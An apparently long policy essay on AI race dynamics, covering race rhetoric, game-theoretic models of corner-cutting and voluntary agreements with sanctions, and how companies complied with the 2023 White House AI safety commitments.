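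In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Yi-Ling Liu's Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, traces American fears of losing an AI race to the reaction to this plan. Gal spoke about the same plan at the Tokyo symposium, and Krakovna (2017), in *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, was encouraged to hear that its goals included "forming robust AI safety and control mechanisms". An American official who had heard only about the 2030 target would have found China more frightening than one who had heard Gal.

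Politicians also use race talk to argue against regulation, which can weaken safety even if developers' beliefs about each other don't change. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. If legislators drop a testing requirement for this reason, A and B both lose a reason to run the test.

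*Mutually Assured Deregulation* adds that the arms-race story reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". If so, texts like the Tokyo Statement partly result from the rhetoric they oppose, because governments that believe they are racing will agree to little else. This does not explain the Tokyo Statement, however, which came from researchers rather than governments.

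### The reply that rhetoric follows incentives

Sceptics can answer that people talk about a race because they are in one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly concede this, accepting that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for a small pool of skilled researchers and states were announcing ambitions to lead. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) goes further and argues that an AI race had long been under way in practice, although it too argues that people should stop thinking in terms of rival groups.

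On this view, better language cannot do much. Rosa and colleagues point out that a race can develop whatever the developers' motives are. A developer that wants to help humanity as fast as possible will hurry just as much as one that wants to dominate a market. Participants in their workshop therefore looked for incentives that would make the winner of a race honour earlier agreements, and suggested that coming second had to be acceptable. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, and examines how three factors affect how much they cut corners on safety: their relative knowledge, how much performance they must give up for safety, and how hostile they are to each other. Talk might affect the hostility, but it cannot reduce the amount of performance that safety requires them to give up.

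Incentives also help explain who talks about racing. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support. People who benefit from talk of a race are unlikely to stop because a conference asked for a different tone.

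The record since 2017 does not clearly support either side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. Liu notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. If both are right, years of talk about a race have not yet led China to join one, so the talk is at best a slow self-fulfilling prophecy. But the simple reply also has a problem, because American talk has run well ahead of any Chinese race. The two sources are not fully independent, since Liu based her article on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues cite.

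There is some direct evidence that talk of an AI race does harm. The new American AI plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Liu reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

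Rhetoric probably matters most where people are unsure about a rival or where politicians are deciding on rules, and least where a company gains from speed whatever its rivals do. However much it matters, the Tokyo Statement did not noticeably change the rhetoric. In January 2025, for example, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

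### Traces in Japan and in later declarations

The clearest reference to the statement in Japanese policy documents is Kanai's set of slides, which reproduces the full text and is on the website of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Officials there evidently had the chance to read it. Other references are hard to find.

Some participants later took influential positions. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿* lists Yutaka Matsuo, who spoke on the company panel, as chair of the government's AI Strategy Council, and Arisa Ema, who moderated the other panel, as a member. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2026) also lists Matsuo as a member of the ministry's council on AI networks. But both were established experts, and the government could easily have chosen them even if the meeting had never happened.

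The same is true abroad. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, another organiser, are both listed in *Individual Signatories* as supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a later appeal for limits on AI. Price had also taken part at Asilomar. Their signatures show that a small group of people kept working on the problem, but they don't show that one text led to the next. When governments issued the Seoul Declaration in 2024, the earlier text they promised to support was the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, according to the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

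The meeting may have achieved something despite the lack of citations. Kanai wanted to build contacts between Japanese and foreign researchers. He reported that Price hoped to continue the exchange and that John Havens wanted more Japanese and Asian participation in the IEEE's work on AI standards. Such contacts can influence policy without anyone citing a statement, especially when the participants have agreed not to quote each other.

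A text can embarrass a company only if somebody quotes it when the company falls short. The Future of Life Institute quoted an Asilomar principle this way in its 2023 pause letter. There is no sign that anyone has done the same with the Tokyo Statement, which counts against it as a public standard.

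## What a mathematical model of an AI race says about voluntary promises

Sceptics of texts like the Tokyo Statement argued that talk cannot change incentives. A mathematical model helps to judge this argument because it shows how incentives shift as cutting corners becomes faster or more dangerous. Han and three colleagues built such a model of an AI race and later added voluntary agreements to it. They found that these agreements can stop developers from cutting corners, provided that someone punishes those who break them.

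### How the race works

Two developers compete to dominate a field through AI, and getting there takes *W* steps. In every round, each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them.

- A careful developer pays a cost *c* and moves one step forward.
- A careless developer pays nothing and moves *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1.
- Each round's products bring in revenue *b*, which the two share in proportion to their speed.
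- The first to finish wins a prize *B*. If they tie, they split it.
- A developer that always skips precautions loses everything with probability *p*. One that skips them half the time loses everything with probability *p*/2.

(In the earlier assurance game *p* stood for a developer's confidence in its rival. Here it is the chance of disaster.)

Han and colleagues treat short and long races separately. In a short race, the prize is much larger than the revenue developers earn along the way. One of their examples has a prize of 10,000, or 100 for each of the race's 100 steps, and revenue of 4 per round, so developers can almost ignore the revenue.

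### How strategies spread by imitation

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which models a population of players who copy whoever is doing better. Classical game theory instead works out what a rational player would choose. Their model has 100 developers, each following one of three strategies: always be careful, always be careless, or be a copycat that starts out careful and then repeats its rival's last move.

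Occasionally, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The chance that it switches is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the other developer's advantage and β measures how strongly developers respond to payoff differences. If the two are doing equally well, the chance is 50%. With β at 0.1 and an advantage of 20 points, it is 88%. Developers also sometimes try a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good. The researchers calculate how much of the time each strategy dominates the population.

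### Two thresholds

In a short race, we can ignore *b* and *c* and count only the prize divided by the number of rounds it takes to win.

Two careful developers finish together after *W* rounds and split the prize *B*, so each earns *B*/2*W* per round. A careless developer needs only *W*/*s* rounds. Against a careful rival, it wins the whole prize if it escapes disaster, averaging (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* per round, and the rival gets nothing. Two careless developers tie and split the prize if they escape disaster, so each averages (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* per round.

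A careful population therefore earns more than a careless one when *B*/2*W* is greater than (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. This simplifies to:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But developers copy whatever pays, and that may not be what pays best when everyone does it. In a large population, careful work tends to spread if it earns more than careless work against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or careless. Counting in half-prizes, a careful developer earns one against a careful rival and none against a careless one. A careless developer earns two and one, each multiplied by *s* and by its chance of escaping disaster. So careful work spreads when 1 is greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*), or:

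*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Both results match the formulas in the paper. The copycat has the same threshold because, by the time it reacts, a careless rival is already ahead and will win the prize.

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. The table shows what one developer earns per round at four levels of risk, with the prize worth 100 per step.

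| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Careful against a careless rival | Careless against a careful rival | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 70% | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

Han and colleagues divide the range into three zones. The innovation zone is below 33%, where developers cut corners and all earn more by doing so. The compliance zone is above 78%, where careful work earns more and spreads without help. The dilemma zone is in between. At 60%, for example, everyone would earn 50 if all were careful, but imitation leads them to cut corners and earn 30.

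The dilemma zone contains both games that matter for promises. At 60%, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer gains by cutting corners even when its rival is careful. At 70%, they form an assurance game, since cutting corners against a careful rival yields 45 and being careful yields 50. The boundary between the two games is at 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67%. The paper doesn't give this boundary, but it follows from the payoffs. Just above it, developers still need a lot of reassurance. At 70%, being careful is the better choice only for a developer that is more than 82% confident its rival will be careful too. At 78%, 50% confidence is enough.

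In a long race, losing one round matters little, so a copycat has time to retaliate. With *b* at 4, *c* at 1 and no risk of exposure, copycats spread once the chance of disaster passes 25%. Developers as a group would earn more by cutting corners until that chance reaches 50%, so Han and colleagues see too much caution between 25% and 50%, whereas the problem in the short race was too little caution.

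### Better for whom?

Han and colleagues call an outcome collectively better when it raises developers' average payoff. Users, bystanders and governments have no payoffs in the model. The researchers describe risk-taking as beneficial in the innovation zone, which includes a 30% chance of disaster, but people outside the industry could reasonably object.

The innovation zone also depends on counting the prize per round, which makes a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast worth 1.5 times as much. That is reasonable if the winner can go straight on to another race, but harder to justify for a prize that can be won only once, such as superintelligence. If we count the prize once, two careful developers get *B*/2 each and two careless ones get (1 − *p*)*B*/2. The pair then does better by being careful at any risk above zero, so the innovation zone disappears. Careful work would spread unaided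 at risks above 67%, whatever the value of *s*, and the dilemma would cover risks from 0 to 67%.

### An agreement that developers can refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let each pair of developers make an agreement before they race. Either may offer to be careful in every round, but the agreement takes effect only if both accept. This gives five strategies:

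| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Careful if the rival also commits, careless if not; punishes a rival that commits and then cheats |
| Free-rider | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always careless |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always careless |
| Independent | No | Always careful |

Punishment slows the cheat down, but it also slows the punisher, because punishing takes effort. In one example, the cheat drops from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5, and the punisher drops from 1 to 0.7. The cheat is half a step ahead after the first round, but the punisher overtakes it within three more. In a second version of the model, an outside institution does the punishing, and the researchers suggest the European Union or the United Nations for this role. The open risk-taker, which never promised anything, goes unpunished in both versions.

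The payoffs at 60% risk show why this works. Two punishers keep the agreement and earn 50 each. If either developer is an open risk-taker, there is no agreement, so both race and earn 30 each. Refusing to commit therefore never earns more than committing, and committing earns more when the rival also commits. At 20% risk, two punishers still earn 50 each, but two open risk-takers earn 60 each, so refusing earns more. Leaving aside the small cost of making an agreement, the advantage shifts from refusing to committing at 33% risk, which is also where careful work becomes better for developers as a group.

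Much of the benefit comes from making the promise conditional. A developer that commits can still race if a rival openly refuses to commit. It can be exploited only by a rival that commits and then races anyway, which is the behavior the sanction is meant to address.

An earlier paper on the same race, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), had studied sanctions and rewards without any prior promise. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the arrangements side by side:

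| Zone | No sanctions | Sanctions on all risk-taking | Sanctions only on broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation (under 33%) | Developers cut corners and earn more | Many developers become careful and earn less | Open risk-takers carry on |
| Dilemma (33–78%) | Developers cut corners and earn less | Fewer cut corners, but many still do if punishing is costly | Far fewer cut corners |
| Compliance (over 78%) | Developers are careful | No change needed | Developers are careful, mostly without committing |

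Punishing every developer that cuts corners has two weaknesses in the model. If the punishment slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppresses risk-taking that developers benefit from. If it slows both equally, many developers in the dilemma zone go on cutting corners. A regulator could avoid the first problem by punishing only when the risk is high, but Han and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know the risk until people are already using the technology. A regulator does not need to know the risk to use voluntary agreements.

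The first advantage is only as convincing as the innovation zone. Counting the prize only once, or counting the public's losses at all, leaves much less beneficial risk-taking to protect and makes punishing all risk-taking look more reasonable. The second advantage does not depend on the innovation zone.

A list of signatories can also be misleading in the compliance zone. The most common type of developer there is the independent, which is careful but has signed nothing. Any signatories would comply perfectly, but signing would have no effect on their behavior because they would have been careful anyway.

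### What happens without the sanction

The word "voluntary" in the paper's title means only that developers choose whether to enter an agreement. Once they do, the promise binds them. The abstract refers to "establishing binding agreements to act safely", and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to do this.

Signing the Asilomar principles and the Tokyo Statement was voluntary, and so was complying with them. Neither freed a signatory from its promise if a rival refused to sign. The 2021 results are therefore not evidence that such declarations work.

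If we remove the sanction from the model and change nothing else, a cheat at 60% risk commits, cuts corners anyway and earns 60, while the punisher it has deceived earns nothing. These are the payoffs of the original race without agreements, so the commitments have no effect, and careful work again spreads unaided only when the risk is above 78%. Weak sanctions cause a milder form of the same problem, since cheats reappear in the 2021 results when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Han reports from related work on cooperation that proposers of commitments can get rid of false partners by demanding high enough compensation for a breach.

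This conclusion about bare promises is probably right for risks between 33% and 67%, because the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. It may be too pessimistic between 67% and 78%, where developers would be careful if they trusted each other enough. A promise can't build that trust in the model, because its developers only copy strategies that have done well and have no beliefs about their rivals.

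Reputation might replace a formal penalty. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2023) studied public joint commitments in a prisoner's dilemma where players observe interactions between others. They found that reputation can make such commitments useful even when no institution enforces them.

The race model gives a reason to doubt that a bad reputation would deter carelessness, however. In the original version, a careless developer may be found out and lose that round's revenue. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version in which it loses its revenue in every later round. Neither penalty changes the thresholds in a short race, because the developer can still win the prize. If a company loses customers over a skipped safety test but still expects to reach superintelligence first, its bad reputation has done it very little harm. To work as a sanction, a bad reputation would have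 to reduce the company's chance of winning, for instance by depriving it of the staff or computing power it needs.

### If a disaster hits everyone

The basic model assumes that a disaster harms only the careless developer, which is a strange assumption for a technology that might escape anyone's control. Han and colleagues tested this assumption by letting a disaster wipe out the careful rival's earnings too. In short races the thresholds stayed the same. This result is only weakly reassuring, because a careful developer with a careless rival was going to earn almost nothing anyway, so it had little to lose in a shared disaster.

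This version of the model also assumes that a careless developer is unharmed by a careless rival's disaster. If either developer's disaster could ruin both, and the two risks were independent, a careless pair would be safe only if both avoided disaster. Being careful would then be better for the pair when each careless developer's risk of disaster was above about 18%, instead of 33%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives more weight to shared disaster. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily but below full speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone), and racing at full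 speed regardless of the rival is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, so what a firm does depends on what it expects its rival to do.

One of the paper's examples falls in this middle range. Two evenly matched firms that both keep to the safe pace earn 0.40 in the model's units, and two that race earn 0.345. A firm with a small lead that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340. The leader therefore loses a little by slowing down alone, but both firms gain considerably if they slow down together. The paper does not model declarations, but one would have the best chance of working without a penalty in this range, because the firms already want to slow down together and lack only the confidence that the other will.

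Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model self-interested firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Devices that commit firms to a course of action can improve welfare in some versions of the model, but not all.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

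Rivals need to know enough about each other to verify promises, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that some knowledge about rivals can be dangerous.

In the model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that the AI works safely equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work safely, there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team does not care who wins.

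Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capability | 42% |

A leader that can see its rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. With an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead in capability, so a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker.

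In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but sharing information is sometimes safer than keeping it private. If enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when teams know every team's capability and 78% when each knows only its own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, and more enmity always does. The effect of enmity gives some support to the Tokyo Statement's call for a spirit of cooperation, if a declaration can make rivals less hostile.

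These results are about teams knowing how capable their rivals are, not how safely their rivals behave. If B learns that A is two weeks from releasing a system, B may panic and skip its own safety test, but it has less reason to if it learns that A has run its two-month test. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond when a rival skimps on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

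Knowing a rival's capability may help firms sustain joint restraint when they can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each firm sees its rival's internal models only after a delay. A long delay lets a firm that breaks away build a large lead before the other notices. At intermediate risk, joint restraint can survive only if the delay is short enough.

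*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that both effects could occur in the same race. Verification calms the race early on, when neither side is close to AGI. But if the slower side later learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may deploy an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. The paper proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the prize, which makes coming second more bearable. Participants in the Tokyo workshop on AI races had made a similar suggestion in 2017.

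### Unknown risks and unequal rivals

Under voluntary agreements, a regulator doesn't need to know the risk, but developers still have to estimate it. Suppose the true risk is 60% and two optimistic developers estimate it at 20%. They expect to earn 60 each by refusing an agreement and 50 by committing, so they refuse, and actually earn 30. They face no punishment because they made no commitment. The scheme is therefore least effective on the developers who most underestimate the danger, while a rule for all developers would at least apply to them.

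The model hides this problem because the AI developers in it copy strategies according to average payoffs, which already include losses from disasters. In reality, a company that skips a test without causing harm looks successful, and others may copy it for years before anything goes wrong. If the first disaster is irrecoverable, they will have no chance to learn from it.

The model's two developers are also identical in speed, risk and prize. In a real race, the leader gives up more by slowing down than stragglers do, and may demand better terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) relaxes a related assumption, that every developer is equally likely to race against every other, and examines how the outcome depends on who races against whom.

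With five developers instead of two, and *s* still at 1.5, careful work spreads unaided only when the risk exceeds 94%, while the threshold above which it is better for the group stays at 33%. Extra competitors widen the gap between these thresholds because a single careless developer can take the prize from all the others. The 2021 paper studied agreements only between pairs, so it doesn't address what four willing developers should do about a fifth that refuses.

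### Paying to catch cheats

In the 2021 model, cheating becomes apparent after one round. Real developers can hide a skipped test for much longer, and checking for skipped tests costs money. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes that cost in a model of two countries that pause their most advanced AI research. As in the 2021 paper, joining is voluntary, and a country that catches the other cheating can retaliate, here by restarting its own programme.

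In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1 from a joint race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time. If the other does find out in time, both race and get 1. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the temptation to cheat, because cheating then yields about 2.5 on average (32% of 1 plus 68% of 3.2), the same as pausing. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which may be too often if success means a dangerous system.

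Inspection gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, so the time the one behind would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to fewer than six after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which raises the cost of monitoring until it exceeds the value of the pause after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan concedes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates are only illustrations. The mechanism is more credible than the numbers, and it implies that rivals may lose the ability to check a promise while it is still in force, even if they could check it when they signed.

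### How people play the race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han used a version of this race with *s* at 1.5 and three caps on risk, one in each zone. If people behaved like the developers in the model, nearly everyone would be careless when the cap was 10% and careful when it was 90%.

The players were much less sensitive to risk. They chose the unsafe option 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% under both other caps. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, because an updated model predicted clearer differences at low risk.

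The thresholds of 33% and 78% do not apply exactly to the game people played, because its prize was smaller relative to each round's earnings and moving faster did not end the race sooner. But the researchers also worked out the equilibria for that game. At 90%, the only equilibrium was to begin carefully and then copy the rival. To fit the players' actual choices, the researchers had to assume that players responded only weakly to payoffs and often chose at random.

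This makes the precise thresholds a poor guide to what people will do, and it weakens the prediction that developers will choose to be careful once the danger is great enough. Players could not make promises, so the experiment provides no evidence about them. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns among the things to test next. For now, the finding that voluntary agreements with sanctions can stop corner-cutting in this race comes from calculations about hypothetical developers.

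## The companies' commitments to the White House in 2023

In 2023 and 2024 the Biden administration persuaded 16 AI companies to sign eight promises about safety, security and public trust. Breaking one carried no penalty, so in Han and colleagues' model these were voluntary agreements without the sanction. They still went further than the Asilomar principles, because companies, rather than individuals, signed them and researchers could check much of the wording against what the companies published.

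### How the administration obtained them

The administration started with the leading AI companies. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the official fact sheet, describes a May 2023 meeting where President Biden and the vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies asked for another meeting on cybersecurity, and officials consulted 20 other governments. On 21 July, Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

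Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies had reasons to sign beyond goodwill, since the administration was drafting an executive order and members of Congress had introduced several AI bills. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) judged the commitments much weaker than those bills and warned that opponents of tougher laws could use the commitments to delay them. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from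 Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), White House chief of staff Jeff Zients promised to "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments. But he conceded that legislation was necessary, and Michigan Public found no clear plan for holding a company to account.

### Eight promises, none of them about speed

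The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It uses "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its dangers. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Bearing on speed or scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models for dangers such as help with weapons, using staff and outside experts | Takes time, but with no minimum length and no result that blocks release |
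| 2. Information sharing | Join a forum for exchanging safety practices and warnings | None |
| 3. Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | None |
| 4. Outside reporting | Reward people who find and report flaws | None |
| 5. Labelling | Develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images | None |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models | Adds some work to each release |
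| 7. Research on social risks | Study bias and privacy, and empower safety teams | Uses staff and money, but with no amount given |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support frontier AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | Encourages development |

The first commitment comes closest to restraining a race. It does not limit speed, but it is a promise not to cut corners, and a company that had planned no tests would have to delay its release to keep it. However, a developer could replace a two-month test with a two-week one without breaking any clause. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* also observes that the text does not specify how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, publish it and release the model anyway.

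The promise to test also applies only to "major public releases", so a company could train ever larger models and use them internally as fast as it liked. The third commitment, to protect models from theft, covers unreleased models, but it also protects a company's lead over its rivals.

### Which models the promises covered

Some of the commitments apply only to certain models, which the July and September 2023 texts define differently. In the July text, they apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they apply to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model.

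If a company's best model is well behind GPT-4 and its next one closes half the gap, only the September wording covers the new model. The wording probably changed because several of the companies that joined in September were not competing at the frontier and might never have released a model that the July text covered.

The July wording also does not define "current". If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, and the leading companies' later flagship models are all above it. If the threshold rises with each release, a company in second place could launch a model slightly weaker than the leader's without any duty to test it. That gap would be harmful in a race, because a company that has fallen behind has a reason to hurry. The September wording closes it by comparing each company's new models with its own earlier ones, but does not state whether it replaces the July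 text for the first seven signatories.

The September text is looser in other respects. Companies commit to red-teaming and sharing information only as far as privacy laws, regulations and their contracts allow. They commit to paying attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they would presumably judge relevance themselves.

Senator Mark Warner (2023) welcomed the commitments in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but pointed out that some applied only to the company's largest models.

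### How the companies scored

The most detailed check on these promises is the study by Wang and colleagues. They applied their 30 yes-or-no indicators to 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 judgements. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The vague wording of the commitments caused many of the disagreements, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

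The average of 53% is about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The scores on testing are the most relevant to corner-cutting. Seven companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming and eight had published evidence of external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. Five of the 16 had reported safety evaluations of their main model.

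Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none earned all three points. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but that figure includes full marks for Palantir, which the text lists among the companies that scored zero.) Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

The companies' highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated content, but that average includes companies that got full marks without making any audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

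### What a point means

A company earned a point if the researchers found public evidence that it had done what an indicator described. The scores therefore measure disclosure, and can overstate or understate compliance.

A company that complied without publishing evidence scored zero, although only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to publish any. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, so their security was probably better than the 17% score suggests. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that others could have disclosed more without endangering their models.

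On the other hand, a company could earn a point for something it was already doing. The law firm WilmerHale observed in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already practised red-teaming when the first seven signed. Wang and colleagues' automated searches covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so a test from February could count towards a promise that no company signed until July.

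The researchers also gave companies credit for a helpful step when their other conduct worked against the commitment. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

OpenAI's score of 83% therefore does not mean that it kept 83% of its promises, or that signing caused it to keep them. To show that signing changed what companies did, the study would need at least scores on the same measures from before July 2023, and preferably scores for similar companies that never signed. It has neither. Its strongest finding is that more than a year after signing, most companies had not shown the public that they were doing much of what they had promised.

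MIT Technology Review reached similar conclusions by asking the companies. Wang and colleagues report that six of the first seven signatories replied a year after signing. Their answers contained more evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than of sharing information or publishing reports.

### Why early signatories scored higher

The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the gap is wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

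Six of the seven early signatories were also Forum members, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The exception, Inflection, signed in July 2023 but did not join the Forum. It scored 37%, below the average for the September group. One company's score is not conclusive, but it counts against the idea that signing early made companies more careful or more open.

The top six companies all develop or deploy the most powerful models at scale. The commitments were written with such companies in mind, and many of the indicators fit a company like Salesforce or Palantir poorly. Size does not explain the scores well. Apple and Nvidia, which are among the most valuable companies in the world, scored 13% and 50%, while the much smaller Anthropic scored 80%.

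The Forum also selects for what the study measured. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists among its membership criteria a track record of safety, which applicants must demonstrate through documentation, review processes and research. Companies with many safety documents could therefore join more easily and would also score better. Membership itself largely accounted for one further point, for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, but that added only 3 percentage points to a score, and the gap was 34.

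### Sharing information with rivals

The second commitment comes closest to the cooperation on safety that Asilomar principle 5 called for, because it asks rivals to exchange safety practices and warnings. The fifth also asks companies to work together, but only on ways to identify AI-generated content. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only nine had shown that they shared non-public information with other companies, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shown that they shared it with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

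The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel between the leading companies. The Forum's *Publications* dates the launch to 26 July 2023, five days after the first companies promised to "establish or join" such a body. That is too soon for the promise to have prompted the plan, so the founders were probably already preparing the Forum when they agreed to the wording.

Formal sharing took much longer. Members signed an agreement in March 2025, about 20 months after the White House announcement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

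- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons

Sharing is voluntary and was at first limited to members. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. The update does not report how often members shared information or whether a warning ever delayed a release. Sharing with governments is also still voluntary. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats it as separate from incident reporting, and the web version describes exchanges that may be informal and depend on what both sides find useful.

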